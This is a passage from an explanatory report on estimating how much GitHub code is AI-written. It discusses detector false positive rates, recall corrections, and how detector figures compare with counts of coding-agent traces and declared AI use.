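Code from before AI assistants is certainly human-written (section 1), so b = 0 and the equation for q reduces to q = f. The share of this code that a detector flags is therefore the detector's false positive rate.

Daniotti and colleagues' corrected estimate for the United States starts at about zero in 2020, which suggests the false positive rate they assumed was about right for human code from that year. The estimate rises sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A gradual change in human style would not produce jumps at those times, so the detector was almost certainly detecting real AI use.

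The jumps are weaker evidence of the level of AI use at the end of 2024, because human style may also have changed (see section 1). Suppose that by 2024 this change in style had raised the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.10, and that the detector had a recall of 0.90 and flagged 30 per cent of functions. The true share of machine-written code would be 25 per cent, but a researcher using the old false positive rate would report 29 per cent. If human style had instead become less like that of the models, the reported share would be too low.

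Adding later human-written functions to the training data, as Daniotti and colleagues did, is a partial remedy. But HumanEval functions are short solutions to set problems, so they are weak evidence of how people's ordinary GitHub code has changed.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, chose their human code more carefully. They took it from before each repository's first commit with declared AI use. They avoided the earliest code, which can be immature or follow different conventions, by looking for periods when the repository had reached a mature size and was no longer changing quickly. They also matched each human sample to AI code from the same repository, in the same language, of similar length and from a nearby folder where possible.

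This would measure f better than a random sample from 2018 would, because it removes many differences between projects. It still can't show how people write after AI tools arrive, and some of the earlier code may contain undeclared AI assistance.

A detector can also give a misleading trend. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found that the share of code flagged as machine-written fell over time in half of the repositories it examined, even as better models became available. Developers may have used models less, or more selectively. But newer models may also write more like people, which would lower r, or the human code may have changed in a way that lowered f. The flagged share alone can't separate these causes. The study treats its figures as a record of the detector's output rather than a direct measurement of AI use.

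### Comparison with declared AI use

Researchers can also count the traces that coding agents leave in repositories (see section 8) and the comments in which developers declare AI use, but these counts miss developers who use AI and leave neither.

*Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent had adopted one. A follow-up on newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found adoption more than twice as high, with strong signs that some still went undetected.

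Other studies have looked for configuration files, which contain instructions for how an agent should work on a project. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found them in 4,738 of 36,710 projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active repositories in October 2026 and analysed instruction files from 5,998 of them.

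| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by US developers, end of 2024 | 29% |
| *Agentic Much?* | GitHub projects that use coding agents | 22–29% |
| *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* | Software projects with configuration files for AI tools | 13% |
| *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* | Popular, active repositories with instruction files for agents | 26% |

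The first two figures do not confirm each other, because one is a share of functions and the other is a share of projects. If a quarter of projects used agents and the agents wrote a fifth of the code in each, agents would have written only 5 per cent of all the code, assuming projects of similar size. The figures also have different dates, and Daniotti and colleagues' detector should catch code that a developer copied from a chatbot, which an agent census would miss.

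A configuration file doesn't prove that anyone used the tool (section 8). Of the 4,738 projects with such files, 1,346 had no commit that named an AI tool as a co-author, though some of those projects may have used one without recording it. Combining several commits into one before adding them to a project can also erase the tool's name.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) tried to measure how much AI assistance such traces miss. It used Pangram to check 197 repositories' README files, which introduce a project in prose. Pangram flagged 61 (31 per cent) where the commit history showed no sign of a coding agent. The developers may have used a chatbot, which leaves no trace in the history. But a machine-written README doesn't show that the code is machine-written, so the result can't be used to correct an estimate of the share of machine-written code.

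Comments that declare AI use are more specific, because they often refer to a particular function. Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and collected 19,816 files. They then worked out which part of each file the comment described. They checked 100 of the resulting functions by hand and found that 87 were correctly labelled.

Researchers could use functions like these to measure a detector's recall on real code instead of on code they generated for the purpose, but they would have to allow for wrong labels. If 13 per cent of the functions labelled machine-written were human-written, a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would flag only 79 per cent of the functions with that label. Using 0.79 as the recall would make any estimate of the total amount of machine-written code too high.

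Developers who declare their AI use may also differ from those who don't, for example by pasting in a model's answer with few changes, which would make their code easier to detect than most machine-written code. Mao and colleagues compared AI and human code in real repositories on more than 50 measurements and found much smaller differences than earlier laboratory studies had suggested, perhaps because developers use AI selectively and check what it produces. If so, recall measured on laboratory code is too high for real repositories, and a correction based on it will underestimate their share of machine-written code.
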